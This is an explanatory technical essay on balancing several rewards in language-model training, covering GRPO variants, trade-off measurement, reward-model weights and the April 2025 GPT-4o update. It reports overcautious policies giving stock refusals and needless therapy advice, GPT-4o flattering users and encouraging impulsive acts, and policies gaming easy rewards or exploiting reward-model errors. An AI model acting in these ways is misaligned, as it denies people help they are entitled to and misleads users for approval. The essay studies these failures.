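Anthropic ran into this problem early, in a project that Bai and colleagues describe. At one stage, many policies gave the same exaggerated responses to any remotely sensitive question, and might recommend therapy or professional help if a user expressed the slightest displeasure. The team concluded that it had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness.

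Harmlessness was probably easier to learn than helpfulness. A reply such as "I can't answer that" scores very well on a harmful request, so the policy only has to learn to recognise such requests, whereas a helpful answer takes more skill. During training, the team tracked both scores on held-out prompts and compared them with the range of scores for replies in its comparison data. The policy's harmlessness scores climbed to the top end of that range, where the reward model had few training examples. Its helpfulness scores stayed well inside the range, which suggests that helpfulness could still improve.

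The team's data collection made this worse. Annotators on the harmlessness task tried to provoke bad behaviour, and at each turn they picked the *more* harmful of two replies. This let the team explore how its models could go wrong, but the conversations deteriorated as they went on. Beyond the first turn, the models never learned to give a sophisticated reply to a harmful request. Such a reply might explain why the request is harmful and try to talk the user out of it, which the team called "hostage negotiation". In early trials, the team had asked for the least harmful reply instead, but annotators who were trying to provoke harm sometimes found this confusing and made mistakes.

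Bai and colleagues partly fixed the policies by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts. This share works much like a weight, since each prompt contributes to the changes in the policy. But changing the mix of prompts can't supply missing examples, and some of the later models' answers still showed traces of the habit. In future work, the team planned to have annotators choose the best possible reply to a harmful request. It is unclear how much of the habit came from the ease of refusing and how much from the data, because the team did not test the two causes separately.

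### From rewards to changes in the policy

A closer look at one training step shows how an easy or large objective can take over. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the aim of raising the policy's expected reward. The *gradient* is a list with one number for each of the policy's parameters, and it gives the direction in which a small change raises that expected reward fastest. It equals an average over the policy's own answers:

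gradient = average of (reward × direction that makes the answer more probable)

An answer with a high reward therefore pushes the policy harder than one with a low reward. Training can subtract a typical reward from each answer's reward. The difference, called the advantage, is positive for better answers and negative for worse ones. Using the advantage makes the estimated update less noisy and leaves its average direction the same, because the answers' probabilities must add up to 1. Proximal policy optimisation estimates the typical reward with a second network, called a critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) drops the critic to save memory. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

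Every objective has its own gradient, and two gradients can point in opposing directions. Imagine a policy with only two parameters:

helpfulness gradient = (4, 1)

safety gradient = (−1, 1)

sum = (3, 2)

The dot product of a small step and an objective's gradient, found by multiplying their matching entries and adding the results, estimates how much the step changes the objective. If the gradient is (4, 1) for helpfulness and (−1, 1) for safety, their equally weighted sum is (3, 2). A step along this sum changes helpfulness by 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14 and safety by −1 × 3 + 1 × 2 = −1, so safety gets worse despite the equal weights. This is interference, which can also arise inside a reward model that learns from pooled labels. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, as it is here (4 × −1 + 1 × 1 = −3). Even without a conflict, a much longer gradient can almost entirely determine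 the step's direction.

### When different rewards give the same advantage

GRPO was designed for a single reward. Teams with several usually add them up first and then apply its formula to the totals:

advantage = (answer's total − group's average total) / group's standard deviation

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that this formula can give an output the same advantage whether it earns one reward or two. In an example with two outputs, there are two yes-or-no rewards, one for a correct answer and one for an answer within a length limit. If the first output earns neither reward and the second earns one, the totals are 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and 0.7071. If the second output earns both rewards, the totals are 0 and 2, with an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.4142. The advantages are again −0.7071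 and 0.7071, although the second output is now better than the first in both respects.

Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), applies the formula to each reward separately and adds the results:

| First output earns | Second output earns | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | One reward | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| Nothing | Both rewards | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −1.4142, 1.4142 |
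| One reward | Both rewards | −0.7071, 0.7071 | −0.7071, 0.7071 |
| Correctness only | Length only | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

GDPO then rescales the advantages across all prompts in the training batch so they don't grow with the number of objectives. Without this step, some runs failed to converge.

The bottom row of the table is a conflict pair, which provides no training signal under either method when the weights are equal. If length has a smaller weight, w, GRPO's totals are 1 and w, and its advantages are ±0.7071 for every w below 1. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 therefore have the same effect on this pair under GRPO. GDPO multiplies the length advantage by w after normalising, so the advantages are ±0.07 when w is 0.9 and ±0.64 when w is 0.1, with the correct output's advantage positive.

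Larger groups make GRPO more sensitive to the weight w, but not when every answer to a hard problem is wrong. The answers' total rewards then differ only in the length reward multiplied by w, so dividing by the standard deviation cancels w, whatever the group size.

A simpler remedy is to skip the division by the standard deviation. Totals of (0, 1) then become (−0.5, 0.5), and totals of (0, 2) become (−1, 1). Liu and colleagues found that this adds few distinct values in larger groups, and it failed badly in one of their experiments.

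### What GDPO changed in practice

That experiment trained small Qwen2.5 models to call software tools. One reward, 0 or 1, checked whether the output had the required structure. The other, from −3 to 3, compared the tool calls with the correct ones. The researchers ran each method five times and averaged the results:

| Model and method | Tool-calling accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, before training | 17.9% | 4.7% |
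| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the division | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |
| 3 billion parameters, before training | 31.9% | 58.4% |
| GRPO | 39.2% | 81.6% |
| GDPO | 40.9% | 82.2% |

GDPO did modestly better on both measures, though perhaps not only because of the distinctions it preserves. In a plain sum, the correctness reward has six times the range of the format reward, while GDPO gives the two the same spread. Some of the gain could therefore come from rebalancing the objectives, which a team could also try by changing the weights.

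In the experiments on competition mathematics, an easy objective crowded out a hard one. The researchers trained three models for 500 steps, with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. They sampled 16 answers to each problem. Under both methods, the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached almost the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. A model can earn the length reward on any problem by writing a shorter answer, but it may need a long chain of reasoning to answer a hard problem correctly.

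Correctness then recovered, more with GDPO than with GRPO. After about 400 steps, the model trained with GRPO became less correct again and its longest answers became much longer, while the model trained with GDPO kept improving in both correctness and length. Across three models and five tests, GDPO produced fewer over-long answers than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, less accurate in four and equal in one. The paper's summary that GDPO "consistently outperforms" GRPO therefore fits the length results better than the accuracy results.

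Lowering the weight of an objective that is too easy can have little effect unless the reduction is large. Liu and colleagues lowered the weight on length for the seven-billion-parameter model, keeping the weight on correctness at 1. Weights of 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers on AIME, a set of hard problems from an American school competition, by at most 0.4 percentage points with GRPO and 1.3 with GDPO. The share didn't always rise as the weight fell, and only a weight of 0.25 clearly increased it.

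### Making the easy reward conditional

A conditioned reward is a more direct way to express the priority. Liu and colleagues counted the length reward only if the answer was also correct, which changes the totals as follows:

| Answer | Separate rewards | Length conditioned on correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

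With separate rewards, a short wrong answer is worth as much as a long correct one. Conditioning removes that tie, and with it the quick gain from cutting every answer short. Early in training, correctness now dipped only slightly. The AIME results for the seven-billion-parameter model were:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate rewards | 50.2% | 2.1% |
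| GDPO, separate rewards | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditioned length | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditioned length | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With separate rewards, both methods made the model less accurate than it had been before training. Conditioning raised GDPO's accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above that of the starting model, but also raised the share of over-long answers from 0.2% to 12.3%. This increase is a drawback, though the starting model exceeded the limit far more often. It is also expected under the new reward, because stopping early on a problem the model can't solve no longer earns anything.

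The AIME test has only 30 problems, so a gain of 4.6 points is between one and two problems, even though the researchers sampled 16 answers to each. On the other four tests, conditioning changed GDPO's accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.9 points. Conditioning had a clearer effect on control over answer length. Once the length reward depended on correctness, lowering its weight from 1 to 0.25 steadily increased the share of long answers, as a team would expect.

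The researchers also trained the same model to write code, with rewards for passing tests, staying short if all tests passed, and running without errors. On one set of contest problems, adding the third reward to GDPO cut the share of programs with errors from 13.2% to 2.5%, and the pass rate hardly changed. On another set, it cut errors from 23.5% to 18.8%, but over-long answers rose from 5.0% to 8.5%.

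### From checked rules to learned scores

All of these rewards came from rules that a program could check by comparing an answer with a known one, counting tokens or running code. A reward model trained on human judgements returns a continuous score that is sometimes wrong, so not all of the experimental results apply to it.

One objective can also crowd out another when the rewards are learned, as Anthropic's policies had already shown. It matters less that different rewards can collapse into exactly the same advantages, because this rarely happens with continuous scores in a larger group. But GRPO still discards the size of the gap between answers' total rewards. In a group of two, the advantages are ±0.7071 whether that gap is 0.1 or 3.

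GDPO has a different risk, because rescaling magnifies a reward model's errors, as it did with rubrics. In a group of two answers, safety scores of 2.01 and 1.99 end up as far apart as the scores of a safe answer and a dangerous one. GRPO adds the raw scores, so a gap that small has little influence if the answers clearly differ in helpfulness.

Conditioning requires a threshold. The threshold is obvious for a mathematics problem, where an answer is either right or wrong. A learned score rarely has an obvious threshold unless annotators also label answers as safe or unsafe, as in Safe RLHF. With a helpfulness score, for example, a team has to decide what score is high enough.

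The team also has to choose which reward depends on which. Liu and colleagues make the easy reward depend on the hard one, which suits brevity because a short answer has little value if it is wrong. For Anthropic's policies, the same rule would reward harmlessness only in helpful answers. A policy would then get no harmlessness reward for refusing to help plan a robbery, although a refusal can be valuable because it doesn't help. The difficulty of an objective shows which reward might take over, but the team has to choose the condition based on what makes an answer good.

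### Shifting weight to what the policy has yet to learn

He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, argue that GDPO overlooks a problem of timing. They repeated the tool-calling task and found that the policy learned the two objectives one after the other. With GRPO, the correctness reward levelled off around step 25 to 30. The format reward stayed near zero while correctness was rising and improved only later. The format rule is much the simpler of the two to state, so a team can't tell which objective will be easy from its definition. (The larger range of the correctness reward may also have put it first.)

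When the policy has nearly mastered an objective, the remaining differences between answers are mostly noise. In GRPO they enter the total, and in GDPO the separate normalisation enlarges them. Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting (SAW), recalculates the weights at every step from each reward's coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

weight = this reward's coefficient / sum of all rewards' coefficients

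A reward that nearly every answer earns has a high mean and little spread, so its weight falls. For example, suppose that a group of 16 answers contains seven that are correct and short, one that is correct but too long, and eight that are wrong but short. If the rest of the batch has the same proportions, the advantages before GDPO's final rescaling are:

| Answer | GRPO | GDPO | GDPO with SAW |
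|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 1.10 | 1.22 | 1.64 |
| Correct but long | −0.85 | −2.78 | 0.00 |
| Wrong but short | −0.85 | −0.72 | −1.44 |

GDPO penalises the one long answer almost four times as heavily as a wrong one, because long answers have become rare. This may be why it enforces the length limit so strictly. With SAW, the long but correct answer is neither rewarded nor penalised, and the wrong answers get the largest penalty.

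The gains were small. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SAW raised tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% when added to GRPO and from 33.8% to 34.0% when added to GDPO. With the three-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 36.3% to 36.4% with GRPO and from 35.6% to 36.6% with GDPO. The team repeated the evaluation four times, which averages out random variation in the sampled answers but not differences between training runs. In a summarisation task, a language model judge scored quality and conciseness out of 10 each, and SAW raised the total from 18.2 to 18.8 with GRPO and from 18.8 to 19.1 with GDPO. The same judge supplied the training rewards, so part of the improvement could be specific to its way of scoring.

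SAW doesn't transfer easily to reward models trained on comparisons. Scores with a mean and standard deviation of 1 have a coefficient of variation of 1. Adding 10 to every score lowers the coefficient to 0.09 but doesn't change a Bradley-Terry model's predictions. He et al. acknowledge that shifting the scores affects the result and suggest measuring from the lowest score in the batch, but the weight would then depend on a single bad answer. SAW also gives a rarely earned reward a large weight whether or not the policy can learn it.

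### Counting related rewards once or twice

Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, keep the summed reward and change only what GRPO divides by. The variance of a sum depends on how its parts vary together:

variance of total = sum of each reward's variance + 2 × sum of the covariances between pairs

When rewards rise and fall together, the total varies more, so GRPO divides by a larger number and takes a smaller step. Hu and colleagues consider this useful, but point out that a reward on a large scale can dominate the calculation. In their example with three rewards, one reward's variance makes up about 91% of the sum. Their method replaces the covariances with correlations, which don't depend on scale, and counts 1 for each reward that varies within the group.

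CorrGRPO therefore changes how strongly each prompt affects the policy but never the ranking of the answers to that prompt. In the group of 16, the advantages would be 0.46, −0.36 and −0.36, which are GRPO's values multiplied by 0.42. CorrGRPO also doesn't restore the distinction GDPO was built to preserve. Totals of (0, 1) give advantages of ±0.5. Totals of (0, 2) have twice the gap, but the two rewards are perfectly correlated, so the divisor also doubles and the advantages are again ±0.5.

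GDPO treats earning two rewards as twice the improvement of earning one, while CorrGRPO treats rewards that move together as partly the same evidence. CorrGRPO's view is plausible for code, because a syntax error also prevents a program from compiling, running and passing its tests. When one answer about painkillers is both clearer and safer than another, GDPO's view fits better if the two improvements are separate, as they could be, and CorrGRPO's fits better if a wrong dose lowers both scores. A correlation within a small group can't distinguish these two cases.

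Hu and colleagues trained four coding models with seven rewards. CorrGRPO had the highest average pass rate at every model size, ahead of GRPO by 2.1, 0.8, 2.3 and 4.2 percentage points from smallest to largest. The largest model, with seven billion parameters, solved 24.1% of the held-out problems from its training dataset when trained with CorrGRPO, compared with 15.8% with GRPO and 16.2% with GDPO. But only 80.7% of its programs ran without errors with CorrGRPO, compared with 85.5% with GRPO, even though this was one of the rewards. On tool calling, a seven-billion-parameter model had an average score of 61.0% with CorrGRPO and 58.3% with GRPO. That comparison did not include GDPO.

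### Helpfulness and safety as separate gradients

SAW and CorrGRPO both combine the objectives before calculating a gradient. *ORPG* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates one gradient for each objective and then reconciles the two, using one rule for gradients that conflict and another for gradients that don't.

When two gradients conflict, gradient surgery removes from each the part that opposes the other. In the earlier example, the helpfulness gradient changes from (4, 1) to (2.5, 2.5), and the safety gradient changes from (−1, 1) to about (−0.29, 1.18). A step along the sum of the new gradients improves helpfulness by 12.5 and safety by about 1.5, whereas a step along the sum of the original gradients improves helpfulness by 14 but reduces safety by 1. If one objective has priority, only the other objective's gradient changes.

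When the two gradients agree, the method limits the influence of the longer one. It builds a reference direction in which each gradient counts in proportion to the square root of its length, so a gradient nine times as long as the other counts only three times as much. It then mixes this reference into the step, with more weight the more closely the gradients agree, up to a quarter of the mixture.

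Of all these studies, this one has the test closest to human feedback. The researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 51,000 general instructions. Two learned models in the style of Safe RLHF scored the answers, one for helpfulness and one for harm. The averages below cover three evaluation sets, including HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and three training runs:

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
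|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 |
| Separate gradients, simply added | 5.19 | 6.70 |
| Separate gradients with the conflict rule | 5.21 | 6.71 |
| Separate gradients with the length rule | 5.56 | 6.86 |
| ORPG, with both rules | 5.59 | 6.90 |

ORPG improved both helpfulness and harmlessness, and most of the gain in helpfulness came from limiting the longer gradient. Simply adding the separate gradients produced more than half of ORPG's lead over GDPO in harmlessness, so that part must come from other differences in how the two methods process the rewards.

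The two gradients rarely conflicted directly, and on average they agreed through most of training. The versions without the length rule had no recorded conflicts, and the full method applied its conflict rule in 6.5% of updates, mostly late. In this experiment, the objectives competed mainly through the size of their gradients. That may not hold for harder prompts, because general instructions seldom force a choice between helping and refusing. Averaging over hundreds of answers can also hide conflicts on individual prompts. Training on requests designed to provoke harm would better test how often helpfulness and safety gradients oppose each other.

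The models that supplied the training rewards also scored the final answers, and no people judged them, so a policy that had learned to exploit the models' errors would appear to have improved. On 512 prompts, the average helpfulness scores of the three ORPG runs had a standard deviation of only 0.002, against 0.036 for GRPO. Each run wrote its own random answers, so agreement this close suggests that scores hardly varied from one answer to the next. Stock answers like those Anthropic saw would have this effect, but reliably good answers might too, and reading a sample would show which the policy wrote.

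In mathematics, ORPG averaged 66.7% accuracy, compared with 65.5% for the starting model and 59.3% for GDPO. Gradient reconciliation explains little of the lead over GDPO. Fang and colleagues compared lengths only among correct answers, which has much the same effect as Liu and colleagues' conditioned reward, while the GDPO run rewarded short answers whether or not they were correct. With lengths compared this way, simply adding the separate gradients gave 66.0%, so the result is better evidence for conditioning than for ORPG's rules.

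### What happened when other teams ran GDPO

All three later studies include GDPO as a comparison, which provides an independent check on its advantage over GRPO. The table gives the average accuracy or pass rate in each study:

| Study and task | Model size | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, tool calling | 1.5 billion | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | 3 billion | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| He and colleagues, tool calling | 1.5 billion | 32.6% | 33.8% |
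| | 3 billion | 36.3% | 35.6% |
| Hu and colleagues, coding | 0.5 billion | 26.0% | 26.0% |
| | 1.5 billion | 35.6% | 35.4% |
| | 3 billion | 43.3% | 43.4% |
| | 7 billion | 47.3% | 48.9% |
| Fang and colleagues, mathematics | 4 billion | 60.7% | 59.3% |

Outside the original study, GDPO was clearly ahead in two of seven comparisons and behind by more than half a point in two others. The teams that ran these comparisons were proposing rival methods and had little reason to tune GDPO carefully. Fang and colleagues also trained for only 100 steps with eight answers per problem, while GDPO's advantage in the original mathematics experiments was clearest after step 400, with 16 answers per problem. Even so, these results don't support replacing GRPO with GDPO by default.

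The evidence for SAW, CorrGRPO and ORPG comes from the teams that developed them, and their main experiments don't compare the three with one another. SAW added less than 3% to the time of each training step, whereas another method that calculates a gradient for each objective made each step 2.6 to 2.9 times as long in He and colleagues' measurements. Conditioning a reward adds almost no computation, so it is a reasonable change to try first where one objective clearly depends on another.

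## Measuring and adjusting the trade-off the model learned

A change to the reward is worth keeping only if the trained policy then strikes the balance the team wanted. The average score is a poor guide to this. Suppose a team scores its policy out of 100 on four objectives, before and after training:

| Objective | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 55 | 85 |
| Correctness | 70 | 80 |
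| Brevity | 40 | 85 |
| Harmlessness | 85 | 40 |
| Average | 62.5 | 72.5 |

The average rises by 10 points while harmlessness falls by more than half. If harmlessness had three times the weight of each other objective, the average would instead fall from 70 to 62, but the team would still need all four rows to see which objective had dropped.

### Testing where the objectives compete

A separate score can mislead too if the test prompts are too easy. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, point out that a policy can become harmless trivially by refusing to reply. A safety test therefore needs harmless requests that look dangerous, such as "How do I kill a process on my computer?" Suppose two policies each receive 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones of this kind:

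| Policy | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 98 | 60 |
| B | 90 | 5 |

A test using only the harmful requests would make policy A look safer and miss its 60 needless refusals. Whether B is the better policy depends on how bad its ten harmful answers are, so somebody has to read them. Tanwar and Atanasova's harmlessness specialists were an extreme version of A.

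Prompts where the objectives conflict test the balance more directly. For example, a team that wants the policy to be cautious about medicine but not about cleaning can ask it for a painkiller dose and for a way to remove a wine stain. If the policy hedges on both questions, it has learned one level of caution for everything, a problem that might hardly affect its average helpfulness score. People should score these answers, or at least a different model from the reward model used in training, because the policy may have learned to exploit that reward model's errors.

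### Plotting a curve

Each policy is one point on a graph of helpfulness against safety, and training policies with different weightings of the two objectives gives several points. A point is *dominated* if another is at least as good on both objectives and better on at least one. The undominated points form the trade-off curve, or Pareto front.

The curve helps the team distinguish two problems that look alike in a single test. If a policy lies on the curve but is less safe than the team wants, the reward gives the objectives the wrong weights. If the policy lies below the curve, it could improve on both objectives at once, so the team should look for a fault in the data, the reward model or the training method.

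*Steerable Multi-Objective Group-Relative Preference Optimization with Jointly Trained Low-Rank Adapters* (Karouzos and Aletras, 2026) uses several measures to describe a set of policies. *Hypervolume* is the area of the graph that the policies dominate, measured from a fixed reference point. *Span* is the difference between the highest and lowest average score on an objective as the weights change. *Reversals* count how often raising an objective's weight lowers its score.

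Hypervolume can hide a loss, just as an average can. If three policies score (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.9), they cover an area of 0.48 measured from (0, 0). If a new method instead produces (1, 0.3), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.3, 1), the area grows to 0.52, but the balanced policy, which may be the only one the team wants to release, is worse on both objectives.

Zhou and colleagues also plot each reward against the KL divergence from the starting model. A slightly higher reward isn't necessarily an improvement if the policy had to move much further from that model to reach it.

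### Recovering the weights inside a reward model

When a policy misses the intended balance, the reward model may be the cause. A model trained on overall verdicts has no stated weights, but a regression can estimate them. Suppose it gives four answers to the same prompt these scores:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| Harmless and eloquent | 3.0 |
| Harmless and plain | 2.2 |
| Harmful and eloquent | 0.9 |
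| Harmful and plain | 0.1 |

Harmlessness adds 2.1 points and eloquence adds 0.8, so harmlessness counts about 2.6 times as much. Real scores are less tidy, and the regression looks for the values that fit best over many answers:

score = level for this prompt + β₁ × harmless + β₂ × eloquent + … + error

Each feature is 1 if the answer has it and 0 if not. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, call each β a *feature imprint*. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label the 160,800 pairs of HH-RLHF for 19 features. Two were the intended objectives, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 were qualities that a reward model might learn to reward by accident, such as eloquence and a positive tone. They examined two reward models from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Both had trained on three other datasets, and one had also trained on HH-RLHF.

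Training on HH-RLHF raised the imprint of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and lowered that of eloquence from 1.40 to 0.81. After training, the model therefore scored a harmless text 2.09 points above a harmful one with the same other features, a gap of about a seventh of its full score range (−8.5 to 6.2). For a gap of 2.09, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 89% probability that annotators will choose the harmless text.

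The same reward model scored the rejected reply above the chosen one in 26% of the pairs, although it had trained on this dataset, compared with 43% for the earlier model. The extra training corrected many pairs but also reversed 8% that the earlier model had ranked as people did. (The abstract ties the 26% figure to pairs on which GPT-4 Turbo disagreed with people, but the results give it for the whole dataset.)

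This 26% can include disagreement among people as well as reward model errors. If 74 out of 100 people prefer one reply, even a perfect reward model will contradict 26 of their labels. The replies in many pairs were also hard to tell apart, and GPT-4 Turbo had no preference on 73% of the pairs. When it did have a preference, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs where both reward models agreed with that label, but on only 34% of the pairs where both disagreed with it. Some of the human labels may therefore be mistaken. But the reward models and GPT-4 Turbo are all language models, so they could make the same errors about what counts as "helpful" or "harmless".

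#### What the coefficients leave open

An imprint is only a correlation, so if harmless replies in the data tend to be short and no feature records length, part of the 2.09 could be a reward for brevity. Revel and colleagues tested for one such effect by having a small language model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with the human rankings fell from 74% of pairs to 71%. The odds of a new error rose by 13% when the chosen reply became less positive. Tone therefore had an effect of its own, though not a large one.

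The labels are another weak point, because different language models disagreed about some features. An imprint is also an average over prompts, so a value of 2.09 could mean about 2 points on every prompt, or about 4 points on half of them and almost nothing on the rest, including the medical ones.

The regression also doesn't show whether 2.09 is the right value. To check, a team could fit the same features to its annotators' overall verdicts and compare the ratios between weights, which don't depend on the scale of the scores. If harmlessness had five times the weight of eloquence in the annotators' verdicts but only 2.6 times in the reward model, the reward model's relative weight on harmlessness would be too low. Even a correct ratio doesn't guarantee that the policy will behave as intended, because eloquence may be much easier to improve than harmlessness.

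### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A GPT-4o update in ChatGPT shows how a new reward can upset an existing balance. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025. The new version was noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

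OpenAI explains in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it trains on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers, and that their relative weights shape the result. The April update added a reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data.

Adding a new signal can weaken an old one even if the old one's weight doesn't change. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 on the main signal and 0 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0 and 3. With the main signal alone, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 1 to 0. If the team adds user feedback with a weight of 0.5, the flattering answer gets the higher reward, 1.5 to 1.

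OpenAI believes that something like this happened, but its account doesn't prove it. The company established that it had added the new reward, that the updated model was more sycophantic, and that its release process had no test for sycophancy. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. Its early view was that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

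OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier and shorter notice, was more definite and attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the reward weights or reports a training run without the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal. Such a run would be the obvious test of the explanation.

The checks missed the sycophancy for different reasons. Results on fixed sets of prompts generally looked good, but these tests weren't broad or deep enough to catch it. The safety tests that could block a release concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback used in training the update, so they were poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to win approval at the expense of candour.

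Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, although sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to look for. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the good test results and released the update, a decision it later said was wrong.

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to treating behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also promised to give hands-on testing more weight, improve its other tests and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. In the shorter notice, OpenAI also described a change to the reward itself, giving much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may be a better objective than immediate approval, but it takes longer to observe, and users can remain satisfied with an assistant that flatters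 them.

### New weights, prompts or pairs

The remedy depends on what caused the imbalance. If the separate scores are sound and only their weights are wrong, changing the weights is enough. This needs no new labels, but each attempt needs another training run, and the effect can be hard to predict. In GDPO's weight sweep, halving the weight on length changed almost nothing.

Changing the mix of prompts also requires a new training run. It is suited to a policy that has been trained too little on one objective, as when Bai and colleagues added helpfulness prompts to reduce stock refusals. It doesn't change the reward model, so a reward model that scores flattery above candour will still do so on the new prompts.

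To correct those scores, the team has to collect new conflict pairs. For sycophancy, a pair might contain one reply that praises a user's reckless investment and another that explains the risk. This is the slowest remedy, since annotators must label the pairs and the team must then retrain both the reward model and the policy. The annotators also need clear instructions on which reply to prefer, or the new labels may repeat the old mistake.

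None of this helps if users want different balances for good reasons. OpenAI noted in its shorter notice that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week and that one default couldn't suit them all. *One Model for All* (2026) distinguishes *alignment* to one fixed preference from *controllability*, where the model changes its behaviour to match the preference a user states. A team can leave the balance open in several ways:

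| Method | Training runs for two objectives | To change the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning for each weighting | One per weighting | Switch to another model |
| Multi-objective direct preference optimisation | One per weighting, but cheaper | Switch to another model |
| Rewarded Soups | Two | Average the parameters in new proportions |
| Policy that takes weights as input | One | Enter new weights |

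### Folding the weights into the comparisons

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the best policy under a KL penalty reveals the reward behind it:

reward = β × ln(policy's probability / starting model's probability) + a constant for the prompt

Here β is the strength of the penalty. DPO puts the first term into the Bradley-Terry formula, where the constant cancels, and adjusts the policy until the formula fits the annotators' choices.

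Zhou and colleagues extended this to several objectives. Suppose the total reward is w × helpfulness + (1 − w) × safety, and the team has helpfulness comparisons and a reward model for safety. Rearranging the sum gives the lead in helpfulness that the formula needs:

helpfulness lead = (total lead − (1 − w) × safety lead) / w

If annotators find answer A more helpful than answer B 73% of the time, A's helpfulness score is 1 point higher than B's. If A's safety score is 2 points lower and w is 0.5, A's total score is 0.5 points lower than B's. The policy therefore learns to favour B, although most annotators found A more helpful.

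In a test on 10,000 comparisons about safety, this method did at least as well as reinforcement learning with weighted rewards. It tended to be better on helpfulness, while reinforcement learning was slightly better on harmlessness, perhaps because refusing is easy to discover by trial and error. Language models did all the judging. Training one model took 4.0 GPU hours instead of 13.8. Training eleven models, one for each weighting, would take about 44 hours instead of 152, but the team would still have to store all eleven. The method has the same limits as a weighted sum.

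### Averaging the parameters of trained models

A cheaper idea is to train one model for each objective and average their parameters:

parameters = (1 − λ) × helpfulness model + λ × safety model

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works in *Rewarded soups*. Averaging the parameters of two neural networks usually produces a network that performs badly, but models trained from the same pre-trained starting point stay close enough to average. The method requires the averaged model to score at least as well on each objective as the weighted average of the two models' scores. If the models score (8, 2) and (2, 8), an equal mixture should score at least 5 on each objective.

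Researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise text, once for completeness and once for factual accuracy, then averaged the two resulting models in different proportions. The averaged models scored above the straight line between the two originals, and their trade-off curve was about as good as one from many separate training runs with weighted rewards. The area left between the curve and an ideal point, where less is better, was 0.367 for averaging and 0.340 for separate runs on news articles, and 1.176 and 1.186 respectively on Reddit posts.

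These results are less informative about objectives that conflict sharply. For the assistant task, all the reward models Rame and colleagues used judged whether an answer was adequate, so they had much in common. Zhou and colleagues averaged one model trained for helpfulness and another for harmlessness, and found that the mixtures did consistently worse than their own method.

*Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) suggests a reason. It reports that, for image models, merging works when training has moved the models' parameters in similar directions and fails when the changes conflict. *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026) trains each model on a data mixture that leans towards one domain, so that the changes are compatible before merging. This loses some of the convenience of reusing existing models.

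### Policies that take the weights as input

A single policy can also learn many trade-offs in one training run. Hwang, Weihs and colleagues (2023) did this in *Promptable Behaviors* with a simulated robot that looks for objects in a house. At the start of each episode, they drew random weights for five objectives, including safety and exploring the house, and gave the weights to the policy along with the camera image. The reward used the same weights, so the policy learned to adjust its behavior to the weights it was given.

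With equal weights, the robot scored 0.77 for safety and 0.34 for exploration, and found the object in 60% of episodes. When safety had four times the weight of each other objective, the safety score rose to 0.83, exploration fell to 0.08 and success fell to 50%. When exploration had priority, exploration rose to about 1.0, safety fell to 0.56 and success reached 68%. A separate policy trained only for that setting succeeded in 20% of episodes. Each figure comes from 100 episodes, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

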